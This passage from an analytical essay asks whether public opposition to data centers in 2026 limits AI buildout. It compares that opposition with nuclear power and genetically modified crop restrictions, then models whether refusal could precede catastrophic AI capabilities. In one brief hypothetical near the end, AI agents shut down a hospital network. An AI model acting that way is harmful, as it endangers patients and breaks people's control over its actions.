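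Officials didn't block every cancelled project, either. Of Relae's 16 projects, seven received formal denials, new zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. A developer that withdraws may have lost interest, run out of money or found a better site, so counting every withdrawal as a result of opposition can overstate its effect. The dollar values come from developers' announcements, made when a large number helps attract tenants and tax breaks.

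### Votes and moratoriums

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose to limit them in 40. Montminy's tracker, which uses unofficial results but matches other accounts of the election, lists 50 measures in 13 states for the whole year. All six decided before November also went against data centers, and three more were due in December. Of the 50 measures, 24 were bans or moratoriums, nine concerned a specific project, seven set rules for approval or zoning, and ten were nonbinding advisory votes.

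This record overstates opposition in the average town. Citizen petitions put 31 of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's September list on the ballot, and people rarely collect signatures where they expect to lose. But voters also rejected at least 12 of the 13 November measures that proposed to allow or support a data center. The margins were wide too. Ruddock lists several Ohio towns where more than 70% of voters approved charter amendments against the largest data centers, which many of the measures define as those drawing at least 25 megawatts.

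Some local governments have also adopted moratoriums on data centers before receiving any proposals. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, and Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one for six months. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes these and similar cases. Local governments passed more than 300 moratoriums between 2023 and August 2026, according to Morgan Stanley, and most were pauses to write rules.

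States have moved more slowly. Lawmakers in 14 of them proposed moratoriums in the first quarter of 2026, but only one state had a general moratorium in force by the fall.

| State | Proposal | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year pause on large data centers | The governor approved it | Politico |
| Maine | Ban on new sites over 20 megawatts until late 2027 | The governor vetoed it; her elected successor wants a pause | MultiState, Ruddock |
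| Oklahoma | Moratorium | It failed | Rogelberg |
| Ohio | Constitutional ban above 25 megawatts | Backers missed the July deadline for signatures and aim for 2027 | Montminy |
| Texas | Pause on grid connections and an audit of projects | The governor ordered it | Data Center Watch |
| Georgia | Pause on construction | The governor-elect has called for one | Ruddock |

A federal moratorium is much less likely. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect Congress to keep supporting construction because of the rivalry with China, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of their August report. They think the limit comes from accumulating local decisions that federal policy can't control.

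### Is opposition the binding constraint?

In May, Morgan Stanley wrote in a note about market risks around the midterms that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint". The investment bank Jefferies also told clients that the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors, according to Axios. By July, however, Morgan Stanley's *Data Centers' Political Battle* (2026) described the pushback as "reshaping the buildout rather than stopping it". The bank forecast about $870 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 and thought the figure was more likely to be higher than lower.

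A simple example shows when refusals reduce the total. Suppose developers plan 10 gigawatts of data centers, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Local governments refuse 3, and developers find other sites for 2.5 of those. Opposition then leaves room for 10 − 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 gigawatts. If the grid can connect only 8, developers build 8 with or without the refusals, and opposition does not yet bind. In general, if developers plan $P$, local governments refuse $R$, $M$ of that moves elsewhere, and the tightest other limit allows $G$, opposition binds only when

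$$R - M > P - G.$$

Here the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 2. If none of the refused projects had moved, the left side would be 3, and the country would lose one gigawatt to opposition. Expanding the grid to 10 gigawatts would also make opposition the binding limit, even if no resident changed their mind.

The formula assumes that grid connections in different places are interchangeable, which is often untrue. Suppose that 1.5 of the 8 available gigawatts are at sites that towns have refused, and that no other project can use them. Developers then build 6.5 gigawatts. An analyst would see a national shortage of grid connections and blame the grid, although opposition had removed 1.5 gigawatts. Texas is a more direct case of the same confusion, because the governor's order made grid connections scarcer for political reasons.

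Applying the test to the United States requires converting dollars into gigawatts. Janesville's developer priced its campus at $10 billion per gigawatt. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that projects worth "$271 million" have stopped or stalled since 2024. The figure is evidently meant to be $271 billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion. At Janesville's price, $271 billion is about 27 gigawatts. If the developers' figures include chips, which can bring the cost to around $50 billion per gigawatt, the total is only about 5 gigawatts.

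In August, Morgan Stanley estimated that data centers could be about 38 gigawatts short of the power they need through 2028. That shortfall corresponds to $P - G$. Even at the higher conversion, the refused capacity is only 27 gigawatts, so the refusals so far would not have reduced the national total, whether or not any project moved. But this result depends on how well companies can work around the grid's limits. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025), an earlier report on the bank's research, gives a gap of 44 gigawatts that shrinks to about 13 once companies use faster sources of power. With that smaller gap, opposition would already limit the national total at the higher conversion, unless developers had found new sites for more than half of the refused capacity.

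If projects kept stopping at the third quarter's rate, the total would pass 38 gigawatts within about six months at Janesville's price, but would still be well below 38 gigawatts at the end of 2028 if the prices include chips. These rough estimates make a national limit from opposition plausible within a few years, but they don't show that one existed in 2026.

### Power, equipment and chips

Some of the refused projects would never have opened anyway, because a developer can apply in several towns and build in only one, and an announcement costs little. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found 140 projects, with 16 gigawatts of demand, due to open that year. It expected 30 to 50% of them to be late, and blamed power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026)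 reports that up to 11 gigawatts of the year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

Equipment is also a serious limit. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, by Introl, a company that sells to the industry, reports waits of 128 to 144 weeks for large transformers, so one ordered in early 2026 would arrive in the second half of 2028. On-site gas turbines would avoid some of the grid delay, but the few companies that make large ones have sold much of their output years ahead. Morgan Stanley also cites a shortage of electricians and other skilled workers, and groups the main obstacles as power, people and politics.

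The rating agency Moody's considered chips a tighter near-term limit than local opposition. In May it forecast that data centers would soon use nearly half of the world's memory chips. But only 1.4% of the space in the main American data center markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction, according to the real estate company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). If only chips were in short supply, more finished buildings should be standing empty. The vacancy rate is imperfect evidence, because a tenant can lease a hall and then wait for chips to fill it, and it is weak evidence about sites that AI companies build for themselves.

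Spending is a poor measure of whether public opposition limits data centers. Moody's expected the six largest American cloud companies to invest $785 billion in 2026, and Fortune put the value of blocked projects at 8 to 20% of a single year's investment. Data Center Watch's figures for the first half of 2026 come to about 25%, but they include delayed projects, and companies would have spent the money over several years. Opposition can even raise spending. Morgan Stanley noted that a data center can take three years or more from groundbreaking to opening, so companies that expect tougher rules have a reason to start projects early. Even with the higher spending, companies could have less computing power than they wanted a few years later.

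### Where refused projects go

The strongest argument that opposition will not limit AI is that developers can build elsewhere. Investors told Axios that plenty of states would still take new projects, and that they expected much of the resistance to fade after the midterms (Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026)). Morgan Stanley sees developers turning to rural areas, and building in Canada and Australia to serve American customers. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 300 moratoriums cover fewer than 1% of them.

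Most of those places are useless to a developer, however, because they lack a strong power line, fast fiber connections or enough water. Places that have all three are beginning to resist. Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's huge data center market, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD, a trade publication. Atlanta had by then overtaken Northern Virginia in construction, and Georgia has just elected a governor who wants a pause. If both markets closed to new projects, developers would have to move much more capacity at once, to places with fewer spare connections. Rural residents are also less used to data centers, and Data Center Watch found that the rumor of one could be enough to start organized resistance.

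Moving also takes time, because a project that loses its site has to find new land and apply again for permits and power. Suppose the 2.5 gigawatts that moved in the example open 18 months late. All of the capacity is eventually built, but users lose 3.75 gigawatt-years of computing in the meantime. For a company racing to train its next model, that delay could matter more than the final total. So opposition limits building at many particular sites and probably slows it in some regions, but in 2026 it was not yet limiting the national total.

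### Local costs or AI itself

In February, the commentator Matthew Yglesias argued in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (2026) that people who oppose data centers worry about local impacts, not the technology. If he is right, companies could end most of the opposition by covering the local costs, and a crowd at a zoning meeting is weak evidence of public support for limits on AI models.

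The reasons people give mostly support him. Half of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned the strain on local resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 22% raised quality-of-life issues such as traffic, and about one in five raised economic costs such as higher utility bills, according to Techstrong.it. Among projects cancelled in 2025, environmental concerns ranked first and energy costs second (MSCI's *Can US Utilities Meet AI's Need for Speed?*). A 25-megawatt limit applies to a building's power demand, whether the building is used to train a chatbot or store bank records.

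The reasons residents give at hearings may not be their main ones, because a zoning board can act on noise or traffic but has no authority over job losses or rogue AI. Gallup's respondents had no such incentive to talk about local problems, but their answers were much the same.

The trend in opinion also supports Yglesias's view. Between January and October, opposition to a nearby data center rose by 22 points in Politico's polls. Over much of that period, Quinnipiac's polls showed hardly any change in Americans' general view of AI. If people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked AI, dislike of AI should have risen too.

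There is evidence on the other side, some of it newer than his article. By August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described scattered local fights growing into a national, cross-party movement. Bloomberg reported that many critics feared for their jobs and livelihoods, and Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, sees arguments against AI itself on both the left and the right. Brookings called data centers "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future". Opposition in Heatmap Pro's poll was strongest among Democrats and young people, and young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. But those groups also tend to care more about the environment, which could also explain the pattern.

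President Trump and the investor Kevin O'Leary, who backs a huge data center in Utah, have instead blamed China for the resistance. Researchers have identified China-linked accounts that posted about data centers and energy prices, but Morgan Stanley was uncertain whether such campaigns influenced opinion at scale. Experts who spoke to Fortune called the opposition organic. An influence campaign would also have trouble producing 31 successful petition drives in small towns.

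Paying people tests Yglesias's claim more directly. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes an October poll for Semafor in which support for statewide moratoriums softened when companies committed to pay for the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental impact. That is what one would expect if people object to the bargain more than to the technology. However, a promise in a poll is easier to believe than one from a developer. Lorraine McAvoy, a Wake County resident, said the cost of new infrastructure goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility."

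Trump has reached a similar view. In October he urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" and wrote that unpopular data centers became "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck", though he gave no figures. Earlier in the year, technology companies had signed voluntary agreements with him to build or supply their own electricity. If they do, they can address complaints about electricity bills and shorten the wait for a grid connection. But a power plant next to the data center, especially one that burns gas, adds noise and air pollution that the developer must also persuade neighbors to accept.

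## How long limits set by public fear last

Some investors expect resistance to data centers to fade now that the midterms are over. The limits might then be lifted, or they might stay in force long after people stop worrying. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are the best cases for studying this, because some countries restricted them decades ago, others didn't, and pollsters have tracked opinion ever since.

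### Did fear stop American reactors?

American utilities placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, which many people blame for the end of reactor construction in the United States. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, tested that explanation by counting orders and cancellations. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. They cancelled more than half of the reactors they ever ordered, and about 40% of those cancellations came before 1979.

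Koomey and Hultman think slower growth in demand for electricity was one of the main causes. Demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then slowed to about 3% by the late 1970s. A utility that expected 7% growth would plan to double its output in ten years, since $1.07^{10} \approx 1.97$. At 3% it needed only a third more, since $1.03^{10} \approx 1.34$. Utilities aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which made long construction projects very expensive to finance. Builders had made matters worse by starting some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

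They accept that the Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules, which raised costs and delayed plants already under construction, but they doubt that anyone will ever know exactly how much blame it deserves. By contrast, Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, conclude that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and that a larger fleet could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. But their analysis starts from the old goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors well before they could have come near that number. The fleet also kept growing after the accident. It peaked at 111 reactors in 1990, and 44 of the 94 running in 2025 had started up in the 1980s, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

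*Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and earlier building delays, even though the association represents the industry and has reason to blame public fear. The report also calls the Three Mile Island accident a major setback.

Because of the timing, the accident can't have been the main cause, but public fear could still have contributed. In October 1978, a Harris poll found that 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% were in favor, a sharp reversal of earlier polls. Opponents had been using hearings and lawsuits to slow projects for years, and in 1971 a federal court required regulators to weigh the environmental damage from each plant. So the public caused some of the rise in costs that Koomey and Hultman describe, through regulators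 and courts, but nobody has cleanly separated that part from the rest. Fear probably made an expensive technology more expensive when utilities already had too many power plants. Without it, utilities might have finished some more of the reactors they had begun, but it's hard to see why they would have ordered hundreds.

### Countries that voted or legislated nuclear power away

Austria had already built its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put its opening to a referendum in November 1978, almost five months before the Three Mile Island accident. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, 50.47% voted against. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so the plant would have opened if one voter in 200 had switched from no to yes. Kreisky had staked his prestige on a yes, and some conservatives probably voted no to hurt him.

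A month later the Austrian parliament passed a law that banned any steps toward a nuclear plant unless citizens were consulted first. The owners still kept the plant and its 200 employees ready until 1985. Kreisky and his successors looked for a way to start it up and gave up only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the country's museum of contemporary history. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution. *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* describes how Austrians now treat the rejection of nuclear power as part of their national identity. This limit has been the most durable of all, although the vote was nearly a tie and no accident had prompted it.

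In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, about 80% of those who voted in an Italian referendum chose to repeal laws that helped the state build nuclear plants, according to Vinciguerra (2026), in *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum*. The referendum did not ban nuclear power, but the government had closed the last reactors by 1990. Italy then became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighboring countries. A later government tried to build reactors again, but voters stopped it in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

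On September 23, 2026, Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the law authorizes no reactors. The government has a year to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the climate think tank ECCO, expects the new framework to show that few private investors want to build. The small reactors the government favors could cost 3 to 6 billion euros each, for 300 megawatts. If Governatori is right, cost replaced the referendum as the main obstacle some time ago, and it would keep Italy without reactors even if nobody feared them.

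The German government that took office in 1998 planned to phase out nuclear power. A later government cancelled the plan in 2010, then restored it within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It shut eight of the country's 17 reactors at once and set the end of 2022 as the deadline for the others, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. In 2011 polls, nine in ten Germans supported the phase-out, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation. After Russia cut its gas supplies, the government let the last three reactors run until April 2023, and by then a majority in polls said closing them was a mistake. In a 2025 survey, 55% wanted nuclear power back and 36% were against.

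Germany is unlikely to restart its reactors. Chancellor Friedrich Merz thinks the country should have kept them, but the operators have removed the fuel from the last ones and partly dismantled them. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that a restart would mean rebuilding large sections. However, a group of former plant managers told the government in June that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They know the plants well, but they also want them back, and their case weakens as dismantling continues.

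Deadlines far in the future have been much weaker. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament promised to close all reactors by 2010. It dropped the promise in 2010, with ten of the twelve still running. In Kirchhof, Forstner and colleagues, *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, the historian Arne Kaijser calls the vote "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power". Spain may also drop its planned closures. According to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), Spain adopted a plan in 2019 to shut plants that supply about a fifth of its electricity, and conservative parties that support nuclear power won the general election on November 29, 2026, though energy did not decide it. A government can cancel a planned closure with a vote, as long as the reactors still work.

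### Europe's halt on modified crops

Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops after October 1998, though it passed no law against them. A company that wanted to sell a new crop applied in one member state, and if other governments objected, all the member states voted. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any more approvals until the European Union had rules for labeling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. Only about a third of the EU's people lived in those countries, but they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision. The European Commission could have approved crops when governments deadlocked, as it had for a maize variety in 1997, but it chose not to.

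In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. That autumn, ships from America arrived in Europe with genetically modified soybeans mixed in with ordinary ones. Nobody had died from eating a modified crop, but environmental groups campaigned against them, and supermarkets took modified ingredients out of their own brands. Shoppers gave up nothing they valued, because the first modified crops tasted the same and mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. American officials suspected that Europe was protecting its own farmers. That motive may have made some governments more willing to object, but it doesn't explain why Europe's own seed companies lost so much.

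The halt hurt farmers outside Europe, who had no vote on it. American maize exports to Europe collapsed because growers mixed approved and unapproved varieties and European buyers could not tell them apart. The US government put the loss at about $300 million a year. Europe kept importing modified soybeans, which it had approved in 1996 and which its livestock farmers needed for feed. Canadian growers had a modified flax variety withdrawn in 2001 because Europe bought most of their crop. Inspectors still found traces of it in 2009, five years after the halt ended, and shipments to Europe stopped for a time. Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Zambia turned away American maize during a food crisis in 2002. Its government said it feared for people's health and for its farm exports to Europe. In *Starved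 for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that European influence had kept modified crops from many African farmers who could have used them.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had kept a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe. By then the halt was formally over. The labeling and tracing rules had come into force, and the Commission had approved a modified sweet corn for import in May 2004.

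The end of the EU's formal moratorium on genetically modified crops made little difference to farmers, because it was easier to get approval to import the crops than to grow them. An insect-resistant maize from 1998, grown mainly in Spain, is still the only modified crop in European fields. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation on their own territory without giving a scientific reason, and more than half did. Although the formal moratorium lasted about six years, the EU has had a practical moratorium on growing modified crops for 28 years.

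The first large change came in 2026, for gene-edited plants. Gene editing alters a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot and often adds no genes from other species. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that the old rules covered these plants. On June 17, the European Parliament approved a separate regulation for them, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Regulators will treat category 1 plants, whose changes could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding, much like ordinary crops, according to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment. Governments can still ban farmers from growing the other plants, in category 2, and organic farmers may not use either kind, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* from ISAAA, which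 promotes biotech crops. The new rules will apply two years after the regulation takes effect. By then, 30 years will have passed since the last approval before the halt, and crops with genes from other species will still be under the old rules.

### How long the fear itself lasted

American opinion moved quickly in both directions after Three Mile Island. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* tracks a Harris poll question on whether to build more nuclear plants. Supporters led by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterward. Their lead was back to 19 points by August, disappeared twice in the autumn around the release of an official report on the accident, and stood at 12 in January 1980. The net change after nine months was equivalent to about seven people in every 100 switching from support to opposition. Views of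 the danger hardly changed, with the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" only 2 points higher in the week after the accident than in October 1978.

Chernobyl had a longer effect, although it happened much farther from American homes. In 1976, 31% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants. After Chernobyl, 62% did, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on Roper Center archives. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* reports that 60% were still opposed in March 1999. Polls didn't begin to find the country evenly split or in favor until the 2000s. Chernobyl can't account for the whole rise from 31%, since opposition had been growing for a decade before the accident.

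Ann Bisconti, a pollster who has long worked with the nuclear industry, gives a different account in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021). She writes that favorable attitudes dipped slightly after Chernobyl and were higher by the fall. Both findings can be true, because people can want existing plants to run and still oppose new ones. Poll results also depended on wording. After Three Mile Island, pollsters could shift opposition by 40 points by changing how much assurance of safety a question included.

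Polls that use a new sample each time don't show whether particular people changed their minds. To find that out, researchers must question the same people before and after an accident, which is possible only if they happen to have started in time. In *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), the psychologist Bas Verplanken compared the answers a group of Dutch citizens gave two months before the disaster with those they gave one, six and 19 months after it. Their attitudes were more hostile after one month, had softened after six, and were most hostile after 19. They also thought a catastrophe at a Dutch plant was far more likely than they had before Chernobyl, and this estimate kept rising to the end of 1987. Their belief in the benefits of nuclear power fell only later.

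An early recovery can be misleading, and a survey six months after the accident would have missed the largest change. The later decline could have come from the accident itself or from the year and a half of public argument that followed, and the data can't show which.

Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in the autumn before the Fukushima accident, right after it, and again in October 2011. Acceptance fell only moderately, and people's answers at different times were highly correlated. This means that the order of people from most to least favorable stayed much the same, but the average could still shift. If everyone moved one step toward opposition on a seven-point scale, the correlation would be perfect, yet a small majority in favor could become a small majority against. The Swiss result does show that people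 judged the accident in the light of what they already thought.

*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) found that three years after Fukushima, Chinese residents had regained some of their trust and their acceptance of nuclear power. They were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and much less tolerant of incidents. So national support can recover while sites remain hard to find. The long American series has the same pattern, with a small majority still opposing a plant nearby.

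The American series also shows that general support returned slowly after Fukushima, but it is hard to blame the accident for that. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports 62% in favor of nuclear energy in 2010 and 61% in 2025, a recovery that took about 15 years. Support was lowest in 2016, the only time a majority was opposed, and Gallup suggests that low gas prices had made people feel less need for nuclear energy. Pew found that support for more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 45% wanted the government to encourage it, up from 35% in 2022. No recent improvement in reactor safety explains a rise that steep. Higher energy prices and worry about the climate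 are more likely causes, which fits Bisconti's view that opinion follows people's sense of need.

The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, gives a rougher picture for modified food. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, by George Gaskell and colleagues, reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one, six years after approvals had resumed. In another Eurobarometer that year, 66% said they were worried about modified organisms in their food. By 2019 only 27% named them as a concern. Much of that fall comes from a change in the question, because in 2010 people rated each danger separately and in 2019 they picked up to five from a list. Still, pesticide and antibiotic residues were well ahead on the 2019 list, so modified food was no longer among the top worries. Few people chose gene editing, and most had never heard of it, which helps explain why governments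 could relax the rules for it with little opposition.

### Why the rules outlast the fear

The next table sets the change in opinion beside what became of the limit.

| Case | Opinion | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States after Three Mile Island | Lead for new plants fell from 26 points to 1, then recovered to 12 in nine months | No ban, but stricter safety rules that stayed |
| Austria, 1978 | 50.47% against, and opposition hardened | In force after 48 years |
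| Italy, 1987 | About 80% voted against; about 55% supported new types of reactor in 2026 | A law allowing a return after 39 years, no reactor authorized |
| Germany, 2011 | Nine in ten for the phase-out; 55% for a return in 2025 | Completed in 2023, probably irreversible |
| European Union, modified crops | Three to one against in 2010, less worried by 2019 | Imports resumed after six years; relaxed for gene-edited plants after 28 |

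Limits last longest when they remove what a country would need to reverse them. Germany lost its reactors, and countries that only stop building them lose the people who know how. When American utilities resumed building in Georgia in 2013, their two reactors cost more than twice the estimate and opened about seven years late, partly because of inexperience and partly because the design was new. Plant science also moved away from Europe, and companies that have left have little reason to lobby for a change in the law. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew its applications to grow new crops in the EU a year later.

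Opponents of a restricted technology stay active and organize. The Austrian Greens grew partly out of the fight over the Zwentendorf nuclear plant and entered parliament in November 1986 with just under 5% of the vote. Organic farmers and food brands in Europe have built businesses on the promise of no genetic modification, and the ban on gene editing in organic farming protects them. People like these will turn up for every vote on repeal, unlike voters who have merely stopped being afraid.

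Reactors are also especially vulnerable to a second scare. There were three famous accidents between 1979 and 2026, about one every 16 years. If they came at random, the chance of a ten-year stretch without one would be

$$e^{-10/16} \approx 54\%.$$

A reactor can easily take ten years from the decision to build it to its first electricity, so a government that wants one faces roughly even odds that an accident will frighten voters before it is running, as happened in Italy in 2011. Three accidents are far too few to estimate a precise rate, but the same reasoning applies to any technology that takes a long time to build.

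Governments do repeal such limits when going without the technology starts to cause harm. Germans changed their minds about nuclear power during the energy crises of 2022 and 2026, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation. Italy's government cites the war in Ukraine, climate targets and the growing demand for electricity, including from data centers, as reasons to allow it again. In the United States, technology companies want the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted to power their data centers.

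### Is trust easier to lose than to regain?

Paul Slovic gave another reason for lasting opposition in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), arguing that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 students a list of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. Learning that officials had lied greatly reduced trust, and learning of years of safe operation raised it only a little. The only item that raised trust substantially was a board of local citizens with the legal power to shut the plant down.

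Slovic thought that people notice bad events because they happen on a particular day, whereas good management mostly consists of nothing happening. People also find sources of bad news more credible, and once they distrust a company, they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

This may not be a general law, for several reasons. Slovic's students predicted how they would react, and people do that badly. Verplanken found only a weak relationship between the attitude change his participants reported and the change he measured. People also interpret news to suit what they already believe. When Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon gave 396 British people news about genetically modified food in 2004, bad news again weighed more overall, but less so among those who liked the technology. That fits the Swiss findings after Fukushima. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry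 appeared more for specific events than for general policies, and more clearly for nuclear power than for the pharmaceutical industry.

Trust can also come back. In Bisconti's surveys, the share of Americans who gave nuclear plants high marks for safety rose from 35% in 1984 to 57% in 2021, despite Chernobyl and Fukushima, while the share who gave them low marks fell from 46% to 19%. But that change took 37 years, so it is weak evidence against Slovic's claim. The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim, that people lose confidence within days and regain it over months or decades, depending on what they thought before and whether they need the technology. Distrust can therefore last long enough for a law to pass, and the law can stay in force after trust returns.

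### Where AI differs

Reactors and modified crops were easy to refuse because few people would miss them. Austrians who voted against the Zwentendorf reactor still had electricity, and European shoppers still had soya. AI already has more than a billion users, many of whom open a chatbot every day. American agriculture is a closer comparison. Farmers there adopted modified crops so fast that more than half of the country's soybeans were modified by 2000, and no national ban came close to passing, though many Americans told pollsters they were uneasy about the food. Fast adoption doesn't fully explain this, because Americans, unlike Europeans, had not just lived through mad cow disease, and they trusted their food regulator more. But every year of rapid growth makes AI harder to withdraw.

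Voters can reject a reactor, but they can't hold a referendum on all of AI, which is thousands of products, from spam filters to software that reads X-rays. A scandal over one leaves the rest in use. Companies can also release a new model or feature in weeks, so they don't need a decade without accidents to finish a project, as reactor builders do. Data centers and the training of frontier models are more like reactors, because they are expensive, need large sites and scarce equipment, and are run by a few companies. If fear does produce a lasting limit on AI, it is more likely to apply to them than to chatbots.

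Even there, one of the strongest causes of permanence would be missing. An unmaintained reactor decays, but a company that has to stop using a model can keep a copy for almost nothing and restart it the day the ban ends. The company might still lose engineers to other countries, as Europe lost plant scientists. But to last, a moratorium on AI would have to rely much more on organized opponents and the difficulty of repeal than the German phase-out does now.

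A country that bans AI can still import it. Italy bought nuclear electricity from abroad for decades, and European livestock still eat imported genetically modified soya. AI is easier to import than either, because anyone with an internet connection can use a model that runs in another country, unless the government also blocks access.

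## Whether limits would come before catastrophic capabilities

The timing of a public refusal matters much more for AI than it did for nuclear power. Late refusals of nuclear power still removed most of the danger. For example, a German reactor closed in 2023 was about as dangerous then as it had been in 2011. But AI models become more capable every few months. Once a company has trained a model with a catastrophic capability, a ban can't prevent that model from existing, and anyone who steals a copy can ignore the ban.

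### A race between two dates

The public might refuse to allow the activity that creates the danger before or after an AI system gains a catastrophic capability. The simplest model treats the two events as independent and random, each with a fixed chance of happening in any given month until it does.

If refusal happens at a rate of $r$ per year and the capability arrives at a rate of $c$ per year, the mean waits are $1/r$ and $1/c$ years. The chance that refusal comes at about time $t$ is $re^{-rt}\,dt$, and the chance that the capability has not arrived by then is $e^{-ct}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

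$$P(\text{refusal first}) = \int_0^\infty r e^{-rt} e^{-ct}\,dt = \frac{r}{r+c}.$$

If refusal and the capability arrive independently at constant rates, with mean waits of four and three years, the probability that refusal comes first is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/3) = 3/7, or about 43%. The two waits are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

A constant rate describes AI progress poorly, because research builds on earlier research. If the capability instead arrived exactly three years from now, the chance that refusal came first would be $1 - e^{-3/4} \approx 53\%$. But a refusal takes time to become a limit, as Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If every refusal took a year to become a limit, the capability would also have to not arrive during that year. Under the constant rate, the chance of that is $e^{-1/3} \approx 72\%$, which lowers the original 43%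 to 31%.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because one event can bring both dates closer. Suppose AI agents shut down a hospital network, and public alarm cuts the mean wait for refusal from four years to one. If the mean wait for the capability is still three years, refusal has a 75% chance of coming first. But rival developers may learn from the incident that a method works, and companies may hurry to finish training before a ban. If that cuts the mean wait for the capability to one year, the chance falls to 50%. And if the agents succeeded only because the mean wait for the capability was down to three months, the chance is 20%, less than half the chance people would have estimated the day before.

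The most useful warning is therefore one that comes early and does little harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to being one, but American opinion of AI hardly changed.

### How close the capabilities are

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) gives the date as 2028, or possibly 2029. The news site Digg reported in November 2026 that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, before 2028.

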